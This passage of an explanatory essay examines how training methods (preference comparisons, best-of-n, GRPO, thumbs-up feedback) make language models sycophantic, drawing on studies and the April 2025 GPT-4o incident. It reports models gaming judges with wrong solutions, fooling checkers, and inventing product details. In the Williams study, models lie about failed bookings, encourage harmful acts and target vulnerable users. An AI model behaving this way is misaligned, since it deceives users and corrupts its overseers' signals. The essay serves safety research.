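| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged. The average score across all nine rose by only about 0.3 points.

Earlier training made a much larger difference. ELEPHANT scores rose by 27 to 35 points between pretraining and the end of fine-tuning on examples. On requests for advice, for instance, the pretrained models validated the user's feelings in 37% to 47% of their coherent answers. After fine-tuning, they did so in 65% to 84%, compared with 19% of answers written by people. Some of that validation was surely appropriate, but ELEPHANT does not check whether the user deserved it.

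Some behaviours changed more than the averages did. ELEPHANT includes online forum posts by people who asked whether they had behaved badly and were told by readers that they had. Preference training increased the rate at which OLMo 3 validated these posters from 74% to 88%, and the rate at which it avoided giving them direct guidance from 66% to 84%. But it reduced the rate at which the model accepted their account of the situation from 88% to 71%. A single sycophancy score would not show that these behaviours changed in opposite directions.

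Sycophancy can also rise without preference training. OLMo 3's largest increase on the Perez test, 11.7 points, came during a later stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where rewards normally come from automatic checks of the answer. Tülu 3's score rose only 1.5 points in the same stage. One large increase in one model is weak evidence, but it suggests that rewards based on correctness may also affect sycophancy.

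Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of activity inside each model associated with siding with the user, and measured how strongly different data triggered it. Preferred answers triggered it more than rejected ones in all three models' preference data, so the comparisons pushed slightly towards sycophancy. But the example answers triggered it about as strongly on average, and the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many examples as comparisons.

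That ratio does not show how much each kind of data contributed. A comparison trains a model on the difference between two answers, so it may have more influence than an additional example of a good answer. The researchers accept that their measurements of the data do not prove cause and effect.

### What small models can show about large ones

These results are more consistent than they first appear. Earlier training gives a model a tendency to agree, and preference training then strengthens or weakens that tendency depending on the prompt. The theory of Shapira and colleagues therefore allows for both the increases and the decreases that Yang and colleagues found. It also fits the original study of Claude 2, which was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning and became more so in some respects during it.

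Preference training may also have influenced the earlier stages indirectly. Developers of small models often take their example answers from larger models that have already had preference training. If a large model learned flattery from human comparisons, a small model trained on its answers could learn it too. The small model would then be sycophantic before its own preference training, even though human preferences were the original cause. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the developers of the large models do not publish enough detail about their training.

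Some of the preference data may not reflect human taste. One of the two preference data sets for SmolLM3 appears, from its name, to pair answers from a large Qwen3 model with answers from a much smaller one. If the larger model's answer always counts as the better one, the data reflect differences between the two models rather than a labeller's preferences.

Training may also differ in strength. The three small models went through their preference data once, between 169,000 and 273,000 pairs. A frontier developer can train for longer on a reward model and use feedback from its own customers. In the muscle example, the same preference for agreement adds 9 points under weak training and 46 under strong training, so a small effect in a small model does not rule out a large effect elsewhere.

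Larger models could also be less vulnerable. A model that knows more facts may correct nearly every false claim even before preference training, which leaves little sycophancy for that training to amplify. This would help with factual errors, but less with moral judgments or praise for a user's work, where more facts do not settle what the model should say. Neither the tests on small models nor the theory can show which effect is stronger in frontier models.

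### Training models to win over an audience

Preference training can also teach a model to persuade people who are not its users. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 different audience members, who each chose one. El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

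The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, but the gains were small. The highest win rate was 57.5%. In a check with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

The researchers also had GPT-4o look for harmful content. These are the rates before and after the simpler form of training:

| Content | Qwen | Llama |
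|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Populist election messages | 26.7% → 30.0% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.7% | 1.0% → 1.2% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.0% | 7.8% → 6.6% |

The same nine of the ten rates rose under both methods. One trained model invented a silicone case for a watch, and another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The second method increased Qwen's rate of disinformation in posts by 189%, but only from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate fell under both methods.

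El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, but some of it may come from fine-tuning itself. Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose by more than half, yet its sales pitches won only 50.1% of contests, so the extra false claims brought it almost no advantage. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two explanations, but El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals and with each other.

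The experiment also never had the audience grade each message on its own. If false claims make a pitch more attractive, they could raise its grade as well as its chance of winning. As in ordinary preference training, the same model wrote both messages separately, so it learned what the audience liked, much as it would from grades.

Winning over an audience is related to sycophancy but is not the same thing. A politician's message that attacks the voters' opponents may be what those voters want to hear, but an invented product feature deceives people who would probably rather know the truth.

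### Training runs that change the format

The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same prompts, with the same judge, and change only whether the judge compares or grades. An experiment with image generators in *Pref-GRPO* (2025) comes close, although it changed only how scores became rewards. A reward model scored several images for the same prompt. Training directly on these scores made the images drift towards a dark style, a sign that the generator was exploiting the reward model. The drift became much weaker when the experiment kept the same reward model but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images it outscored.

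One possible reason is that win rates limit what an image can gain from an inflated score. Suppose four images score 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 6.0. Their win rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. The last image would have the same win rate with a score of 3.3, so the generator gains nothing more from a trick that raises the score to 6.0.

The reward model still scored each image separately, so this test does not show what would happen if a judge compared the images directly. The test also concerned image style, not flattery.

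Judging answers separately does not stop a model from exploiting its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as its judge. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in this training, so they could detect reward hacking, a form of gaming in which the model earns more reward without solving more problems.

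In the simplest version, the judge saw one solution at a time and decided whether the final answer was correct. It judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable judgments. As training continued, the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

Comparing solutions could create a further problem. At its best, this model solved about 73% of new problems, so two of its attempts at the same problem will both be right or both be wrong at least 60% of the time. A judge who had to name the better one would then need to decide on something other than the final answer, such as a more confident explanation.

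Giving a convincing but wrong solution is different from flattering someone, and the judge in this experiment was not a user with a belief to defend.

Other comparisons of ranking and grading in training concern performance rather than sycophancy. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites experiments in which training on pairs gave better results than training on individual scores for mathematical reasoning and for ranking the quality of speech recordings. In Atari games, neither was consistently better. Bansal and colleagues compared the overall quality of the answers their two reward models selected.

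No published experiment seems to have changed only the feedback format and then measured sycophancy. Such an experiment would also have to match the strength of training. A reward model built from comparisons and one built from grades can put their scores on different scales, and doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. If the model trained on comparisons turned out more sycophantic, the cause might be stronger training rather than the format. Researchers could rule this out by stopping both runs when the models had moved equally far from their starting point, and by checking how much each had improved at its actual task.

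## Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n answers to a prompt. The scores can come from a reward model trained on comparisons, a reward model trained on grades, or a judge with a rubric. In each case, only the order of the scores matters. If the other answers all score 7, an answer wins whether it scores 7.1 or 10. Selection is therefore relative even if the judge graded every answer separately.

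### How selection magnifies a small preference

Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a prompt flatter the user, and these always score higher than the rest, even if only by a hundredth of a point. The highest-scoring of n answers is then free of flattery only if all n are, which has a probability of 0.7ⁿ. If the flattering answers always score lower, the highest-scoring answer flatters only if all n do, which has a probability of 0.3ⁿ. In a third case, flattering answers score higher than 95% of the frank ones but lower than the other 5%, which are excellent.

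| Answers drawn (n) | Flattery always scores higher | Flattery always scores lower | Flattery loses only to excellent frank answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 0.8% | 67% |
| 16 | 99.7% | under 0.001% | 56% |
| 64 | over 99.99% | under 0.001% | 10% |

In the third case, flattery becomes more common and then less common as the number of draws increases. Four draws seldom include an excellent frank answer, but 64 usually do.

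Doubling every score would leave these figures unchanged, but in reinforcement learning it would double the strength of training. Two reward models that choose from the same 16 answers therefore apply the same selection pressure, even if their scores are on different scales. Researchers could easily test whether the feedback format matters by building one reward model from comparisons and another from grades, then counting the flattering answers each one chooses.

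### The effect of a larger n

Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for how much best-of-n changes the rate of any behaviour, such as agreeing with a false claim:

- change in rate = n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

Here g is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question, and the covariance is taken over the answers the model would normally write.

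An answer with a U of 0.9 outscores a random rival 90% of the time, so it outscores all 15 rivals about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). Any of the 16 draws could be the winner, so selection makes this answer 16 × 0.9¹⁵, or about 3.3, times as likely. An answer at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and a median answer almost never wins. In the first case in the table, the covariance for n = 4 is 0.115, so the rate rises by 4 × 0.115, or 46 percentage points, from 30% to 76%.

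The formula shows that the top of the score range decides the outcome when n is large, as in the third case.

Shapira and colleagues used one model's answers to measure how much the reward model favoured agreement. In their selection test, a different model, a version of Llama 3 without preference training, wrote the n answers. As n grew, the chosen answers still became more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

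The average reward predicted the direction even though the formula depends on the top scores, so reversals like the one in the third case may be uncommon in practice. The result also helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-n made some kinds of sycophancy rarer. But the largest reward model Shapira and colleagues used had only about 7 billion parameters, and all of them were trained on human comparisons, so their test can't show whether a reward model trained on grades would favour agreement on fewer questions.

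### Grading on a curve

Developers also use groups of answers in training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the model writes several answers to a prompt and a reward model or automatic check scores each one. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its group-relative reward:

- group-relative reward = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

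GRPO was designed mainly to save computing power. An older method, PPO, needs a second large model to estimate how well the first should do on a prompt, while GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers instead. *DeepSeekMath*, which drew 64 answers per question, adds that scoring answers relative to their group suits reward models because developers usually train them on comparisons. Lambert describes the resulting reward as entirely about an answer's value relative to the others in its group.

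The method resembles grading on a curve, where a student's mark depends on how the rest of the class did. A group of four answers shows what this can do to small differences:

| Scores | Reward for the last answer | Reward without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7.1 | 1.73 | 0.075 |
| 7, 7, 7, 10 | 1.73 | 2.25 |

Suppose the first group answers an easy question. All four answers are correct, but the last one scores 0.1 points more because it compliments the user. The second group answers a hard question that only the last answer gets right. Dividing by the spread pushes the model as strongly towards the compliment as towards the correct solution, whereas without the division the push towards the correct solution is 30 times as strong. The division therefore works like a forced distribution among near equals, because it produces a full-sized reward even when the answers barely differ.

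### Why subtracting the average is harmless

Subtracting the group average usually doesn't make answers compete with each other. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that it leaves the expected direction of training unchanged as long as each answer's score depends only on that answer. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 100%, so training can't make every answer more likely at once. A bonus shared by all answers therefore cancels out, and only the differences between scores change the model. Subtracting the average doesn't alter those differences. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) likewise finds that the division, but not the subtraction, changes the goal of training.

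A model trained on separately scored answers, without the division, therefore has the same incentives as under absolute grading. This is also true of rubric training, even when the developer compares each score with the average for the same prompt.

Answers truly compete when each one's score depends on the others in its group. For example, some developers encourage variety by scoring an answer higher the more it differs from the rest. Gao and colleagues show that GRPO then also rewards an answer for lowering the others' scores, which makes training zero-sum. In one test, they trained a model to answer opinion survey questions and rewarded it for matching the spread of human answers. With two answers per question, GRPO made the model give the majority answer almost every time, and its squared error against the human spread rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected method, which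 credits each answer with what it adds to the group as a whole, cut the error to 0.08.

Scores also depend on the group when a judge compares its answers with each other and each answer's score is its win rate. Each win is another answer's loss, so the win rates in a group always average 50%, and subtracting the average still makes no difference if the win rate is the only reward. But if a developer adds a separate score for accuracy, the subtraction gives win rates more weight relative to that score, a third more with four answers per prompt. If the judge favors flattery, that bias would then count for more against accuracy.

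### Tests without the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against the division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "done right"), drops both the division and an adjustment for answer length. In tests on mathematics, Dr. GRPO preserved performance and made wrong answers much shorter. The shorter answers probably come from dropping the length adjustment, so they are weak evidence about the division. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tried Dr. GRPO on a model with 1 billion parameters. Accuracy was 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The average gain was smaller than the difference between the two runs.

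These tests used right-or-wrong scores, which can't include a tiny bonus for charm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more relevant test in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 everyday prompts, using a Bradley-Terry reward model, and in one version dropped only the division.

| Result after training | With division | Without division |
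|---|---|---|
| Wins on AlpacaEval (general requests), adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers per prompt | 2.08 | 2.28 |

On mathematics with right-or-wrong scores, dropping the division made little difference.

Li and colleagues explain the gain by pointing to noise in the reward model's scores. When all the answers in a group are about equally good, most of the spread between their scores is error, and the division makes that error as large as a real difference in quality. Random errors should largely cancel out over thousands of prompts, but a consistent bias toward compliments would not. So in theory, dropping the division should reduce flattery more than it reduces useful learning.

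Li and colleagues' experiment did not measure flattery. GPT-4o decided the wins by comparing answers, so a more pleasing style could account for part of the improvement. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division can also shrink the training signal, nearly threefold in groups of 8 and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. A test of flattery would have to correct for the weaker signal, because a model might seem less sycophantic only because it had learned less.

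*Pref-GRPO* also attributes the image generator's drift towards a dark style to the division, which turned tiny differences in score into large rewards. But the win rates that replaced the scores can magnify small differences just as much. An image that beats three equal rivals by 0.1 points wins every comparison and again gets a reward of 1.73. The cap that win rates put on inflated scores may therefore better explain why the drift weakened.

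### When more selection makes answers worse

Increasing n, the number of answers to choose from, raises the score of the chosen answer but can lower its quality. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are mediocre, with a true quality of 5 out of 10, 29% are good, with a quality of 8, and 1% are flattering nonsense, with a quality of 2. The judge scores the mediocre and good answers correctly but gives the nonsense a 9.

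| Answers drawn (n) | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| 64 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| 256 | 8.9 | 2.5 |

A developer who sees only the scores would think the answers kept improving. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this rise and fall in quality as a common trend in best-of-n. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

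*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) traces the pattern to the highest scores that correct and incorrect answers receive. Suppose half of all answers are correct. Their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of incorrect answers follow one with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Correct answers are then more likely to score above 1 (50% against 31%), so picking the highest-scoring of a few answers helps. But incorrect answers are about 17 times as likely to score above 4, and a large enough sample will usually include an incorrect answer that does. The judge's average accuracy can therefore look good even when its very highest scores go mostly to wrong answers.

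Best-of-n has one built-in limit, which is that it can only choose answers the model would have written anyway. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a bound on how far it can move a model from its usual behaviour:

- distance ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The bound is 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16, so each fourfold increase in n adds only a little over one unit. A trick that appears in one answer in 1,000 will turn up in 1.6% of draws of 16 answers, but in 98% of draws of 4,096. Sharma and colleagues selected their persuasive defences of misconceptions from that many attempts.

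Training can go further than selection, because each round makes a successful trick more common in the next. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a flawed automatic checker accepted or rejected each answer, and GRPO trained a model on those decisions. Over 20 rounds, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The model already fooled the checker often at the start, so training had many wrong answers to reinforce.

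### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop at a moderate n, which a developer can choose by checking some of the selected answers against the truth. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* offers a way to estimate the risk from the scores alone, but it is designed for scores that clearly separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Scores from a judge who prefers flattery don't meet that condition. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes another test of the highest scores as a check before release that still requires independent verification.

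Developers can also trust the scores less when selecting an answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes pessimism, or discounting high scores that may be unreliable, and reports that averaging over several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* recommends hedging, which balances a high score against staying close to the model's usual answers.

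Limiting n works best against rare tricks. In the last example, stopping at 8 draws keeps the nonsense to under 8% of chosen answers. But when 30% of answers flatter and the judge always prefers them, even 4 draws raise the share of chosen answers that flatter to 76%. Averaging several reward models won't help if they all score flattery highly, as they may when trained on similar human choices. For a trait as common as flattery, whether the judge favors or penalizes it matters more than the number of draws.

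### One promotion and many candidates

A firm that promotes one of 16 candidates faces a similar problem, except that the candidates can respond to the competition. *Less competition, more meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe, 2018) models candidates who can choose how much risk to take. Suppose a weak candidate's work is worth 5 points on average and a strong one's is worth 8. If both play safe, the strong candidate wins. If the weak one instead gambles on a project that is equally likely to be worth 10 points or nothing, she has an even chance of winning. With many rivals, a strong candidate who plays safe will probably lose to someone whose gamble succeeds, so strong candidates also gamble and luck decides more of the outcome. Beyond a certain number of candidates, adding more never raises the expected ability of the winner.

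Fang and Noe contrast this with earlier work by Ryvkin, in which luck affects the result but candidates can't choose how much risk to take, and a larger field always raises the winner's expected ability. Best-of-n is closer to Ryvkin's contest in that a model doesn't write riskier answers when n is larger. The quality of the chosen answer can still fall as n grows, because the judge's errors are larger for some answers than for others. Incorrect answers with widely spread scores do well in a large draw for the same reason that weak candidates who gamble do well in a large field.

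Adding candidates may also change how much each one flatters. *Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) finds that adding contestants always discourages effort when they are equally able and each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. If flattery takes effort too, each candidate may flatter less as the field grows. The winner could still be more likely to be a flatterer, because a larger field is more likely to include someone who flatters very well. In best-of-n, by contrast, flattery takes the model almost no effort, and generating more answers doesn't change how much it flatters in each one.

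For university admissions with many applicants, Fang and Noe suggest approving more people than there are places and drawing lots among them. This reduces risk-taking without lowering the quality of those admitted. A developer could similarly set a pass mark and choose at random among the answers that reach it. In the example with flattering nonsense, a pass mark of 8 and 16 draws would give an average quality of 7.8, higher than best-of-n achieves with any n. Where 30% of answers flatter and both kinds pass, the chosen answer would flatter 30% of the time, however many answers the developer drew. But if the mark is so high that only flattering answers reach it, a large draw will again almost always produce flattery.

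## Pleasing the judge under absolute grades

Workers and AI models can gain by pleasing a judge who grades them, even when they have no rival to beat. Workers who flatter their supervisors tend to get better ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, partly by training it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers.

Most studies of pleasing the judge have no ranked group, so they can show that it is rewarded under absolute grades, but not whether it is rewarded more or less than under ranking.

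### Flattery and job ratings

*Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) combines 18 articles on how people try to control the impression they make in job interviews and at work. It separates tactics aimed at the other person, such as flattery, favours and agreement, from tactics aimed at looking competent, such as self-promotion. The first group is roughly what other researchers call ingratiation.

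| Correlation with the rating | In interviews | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery, favours and agreement | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Self-promotion and similar tactics | 0.24 | 0.18 (could be chance) |

If ingratiation and ratings both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.25 means that a worker who ingratiates herself more than 84% of her colleagues do can expect a rating at about the 60th percentile, compared with the 50th for a worker who does so an average amount. Peck and Levashina argue that boasting works better on an interviewer, who has little other information, than on a supervisor who has watched the employee work for months. Being likeable still helps with the supervisor.

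The figure of 0.25 is less certain than it looks, because about 3,700 of the 4,113 people in its four samples belong to a single sample. In the other three, the supervisor whom the workers tried to please also rated them. The correlation in those three was only 0.15 before correction for unreliable measurement and 0.28 after it.

Earlier meta-analyses had similar findings. Gordon, in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly stronger one on liking. Supervisors can apparently come to like a flatterer without raising the grade much. According to Peck and Levashina's summary, Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003) found that ingratiation correlated with ratings at 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in real workplaces. But Higgins, Judge and Ferris often pooled job ratings with interview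 ratings and measures of career success. Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009) found that impression management of all kinds correlated at 0.47 with interview ratings but only 0.15 with job performance ratings.

Bias may not explain all of the link between ingratiation and ratings. In *Ingratiating with bosses for favourable performance ratings*, Asadullah, Siddiquei and colleagues (2023) studied hospitality teams and found that how much people helped their colleagues and how safe the team felt to its members fully accounted for the link statistically. If that is right, the supervisors were partly rewarding useful behaviour. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since a worker who gets a good rating has a reason to be pleasant to the person who gave it.

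Who gives the rating also matters. Peck and Levashina found a correlation of 0.27 between impression management and interview ratings when the rater was the interviewer whom the candidate tried to impress. When an observer did the rating, the correlation was 0.11 and could have been due to chance. They had too few studies to make the same comparison for job ratings.

These meta-analyses suggest that k, the weight of influence relative to effort in the contest model, is above zero when supervisors rate workers in the ordinary way. None of them separates free ratings from forced ones, so they cannot show whether a forced distribution would raise k.

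### Leniency and inflated grades

Leniency means giving higher grades than the work deserves. A supervisor may be lenient to avoid an argument, protect a worker's bonus or keep the team's support.

Leniency changes who has a reason to flatter. Suppose four workers deserve the marks in the first column below, the supervisor rounds to a whole grade from 1 to 5, and flattery raises her opinion of a worker by 0.35 points. A lenient supervisor adds one point to everyone's mark.

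| Deserved mark | Strict grade | Strict, with flattery | Lenient grade | Lenient, with flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3.9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3.4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2.9 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Flattery raises the grades of the first and third workers under the strict supervisor, but only the third worker's grade under the lenient one. The first two already have a 5 from the lenient supervisor, which neither flattery nor better work can raise.

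Leniency can also cause rating inflation. Once most people get a 5, a 4 looks like a reprimand, so a supervisor who wants to avoid offence has to give even more 5s. People who would once have been content with a 4 then have a reason to seek the supervisor's favour to get a 5.

Flattery may itself cause grade inflation, since all the grades go up if everybody flatters the supervisor. A firm that sees only the grades may conclude that its staff have improved.

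A supervisor who is generous only to the people she likes is a greater danger to honest workers than one who is lenient towards everybody, since equal leniency is at least impartial. Absolute grading, unlike a quota, doesn't limit how many of her favorites she can reward.

### Teachers whom students rate highly

Universities often ask students to rate each teacher on a scale, so teachers too receive absolute grades from people they can please. Ratings alone cannot show whether popular teachers teach well, because good students may choose them. Two studies avoided this problem by using universities that assigned students to teachers at random.

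Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied the US Air Force Academy, where students in different sections of a compulsory course sit the same exams. Professors whose students did well in the current course got higher ratings from students, but those students did worse in later, more advanced courses. Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors*, studied Bocconi University in Milan and also measured teachers by how their students did in later courses. The more effective teachers tended to get lower ratings, and ratings also varied with the weather.

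A student can tell whether a course was pleasant and prepared her for the exam, but not yet how much it will help her next year. Drilling students for the exam is real work that they, as judges, can see, but it displaces work that they can't. It is therefore closer to influence activity than to flattery, and a teacher may do it without thinking about ratings.

Neither study compared ratings with rankings. Students ranking their teachers would probably have rewarded the same things, since they would still have judged them before knowing what they had learned.

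### Training on users' approval

Chatbot users are in much the same position as those students. They see at once whether an answer is pleasant, but may find out only later whether it was good advice. They also usually see one answer at a time, so the free feedback developers can get from them is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rather than a comparison.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a serious failure of this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, before any company had described one. They used a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that needs no pairs and makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. A small Llama model talked to simulated users, another AI model supplied the users' ratings, and the researchers trained the first model on those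 ratings and repeated the cycle.

| Conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user longs to take drugs, steal or hurt someone | Encourage it |
| A booking fails because of a software error | Pretend that it succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

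The model behaved well in nearly all of these situations before training, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few cycles. Williams and colleagues saw similar changes in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In a second experiment, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everybody else sensible advice. Unlike a paid labeller, a user reveals a lot about herself in conversation, so the model can learn to treat her differently. This problem comes from having the user as the judge rather than from absolute grading, because a user who compared two answers to her own question would reveal just as much.

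Standard tests often missed the change. On two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, the trained models often scored about the same as before training, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were open to manipulation.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the study shows how training on flawed approval affects a model, not how often real people approve of bad advice. Williams and colleagues attributed the behaviour to the feedback rather than to KTO, so they expected other training methods to produce it too. They did not test this with comparisons.

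### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI, which had about 500 million weekly users, released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

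OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and gave it fresher data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial when testing it separately. It concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks had probably amplified the resulting increase.

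A made-up example shows how a small extra reward can do this. Suppose a frank answer earns 7 points from the main signal and 4 from users' clicks, while a flattering one earns 6 from the main signal and 8 from clicks.

| Weight on users' clicks | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 30% | 6.1 | 6.6 |

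Training still favours the frank answer when the secondary signal has a weight of 10%, but at 30% it favours the flattering one, even though the main signal still scores the frank answer higher. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its signals.

Several tests could have caught the problem. OpenAI's automatic tests gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, liked it. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and later called this the wrong decision.

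Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions on users, who preferred the answers from one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people, but was overruled. Staff later concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI also blames user feedback in its published accounts, though in the longer one it divides the blame among several changes.

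The episode is good evidence that grades from users can make a model more sycophantic, but poor evidence about how ranking compares with grading. A thumbs-up is an absolute grade, but the A/B tests that helped HH win also included side-by-side comparisons. OpenAI did not say what kind of feedback its main reward signal was based on. If that signal came from comparisons, as such signals often do, comparisons by one group of judges were restraining the sycophancy that grades from another group encouraged.

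Memory may also have contributed, along with the clicks. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested something similar on 14 models, without retraining them, by putting a one-paragraph description of the user directly before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, including 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus.

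### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it promised to test each model for sycophancy before release and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when users in A/B tests liked the model. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers.

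OpenAI also changed the training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before it answers. In early tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with free users and 75% less common with paying ones.

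Users' absolute grades of how much they liked an answer had helped make the model sycophantic, and OpenAI used another absolute grade, of how sycophantic an answer was, to undo the damage. If the same kind of grader supplied both the reward and the test results, part of the improvement could come from the model learning what that grader overlooks. A check by a different grader would be stronger evidence.

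OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some users found GPT-5 colder. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new model was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end.

### One heart per thousand messages

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran a more controlled test on users of Meta's chatbot, who can mark messages with a heart and do so for about one in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, varying only the weight of predicted hearts alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

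| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The answers became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model also learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation.

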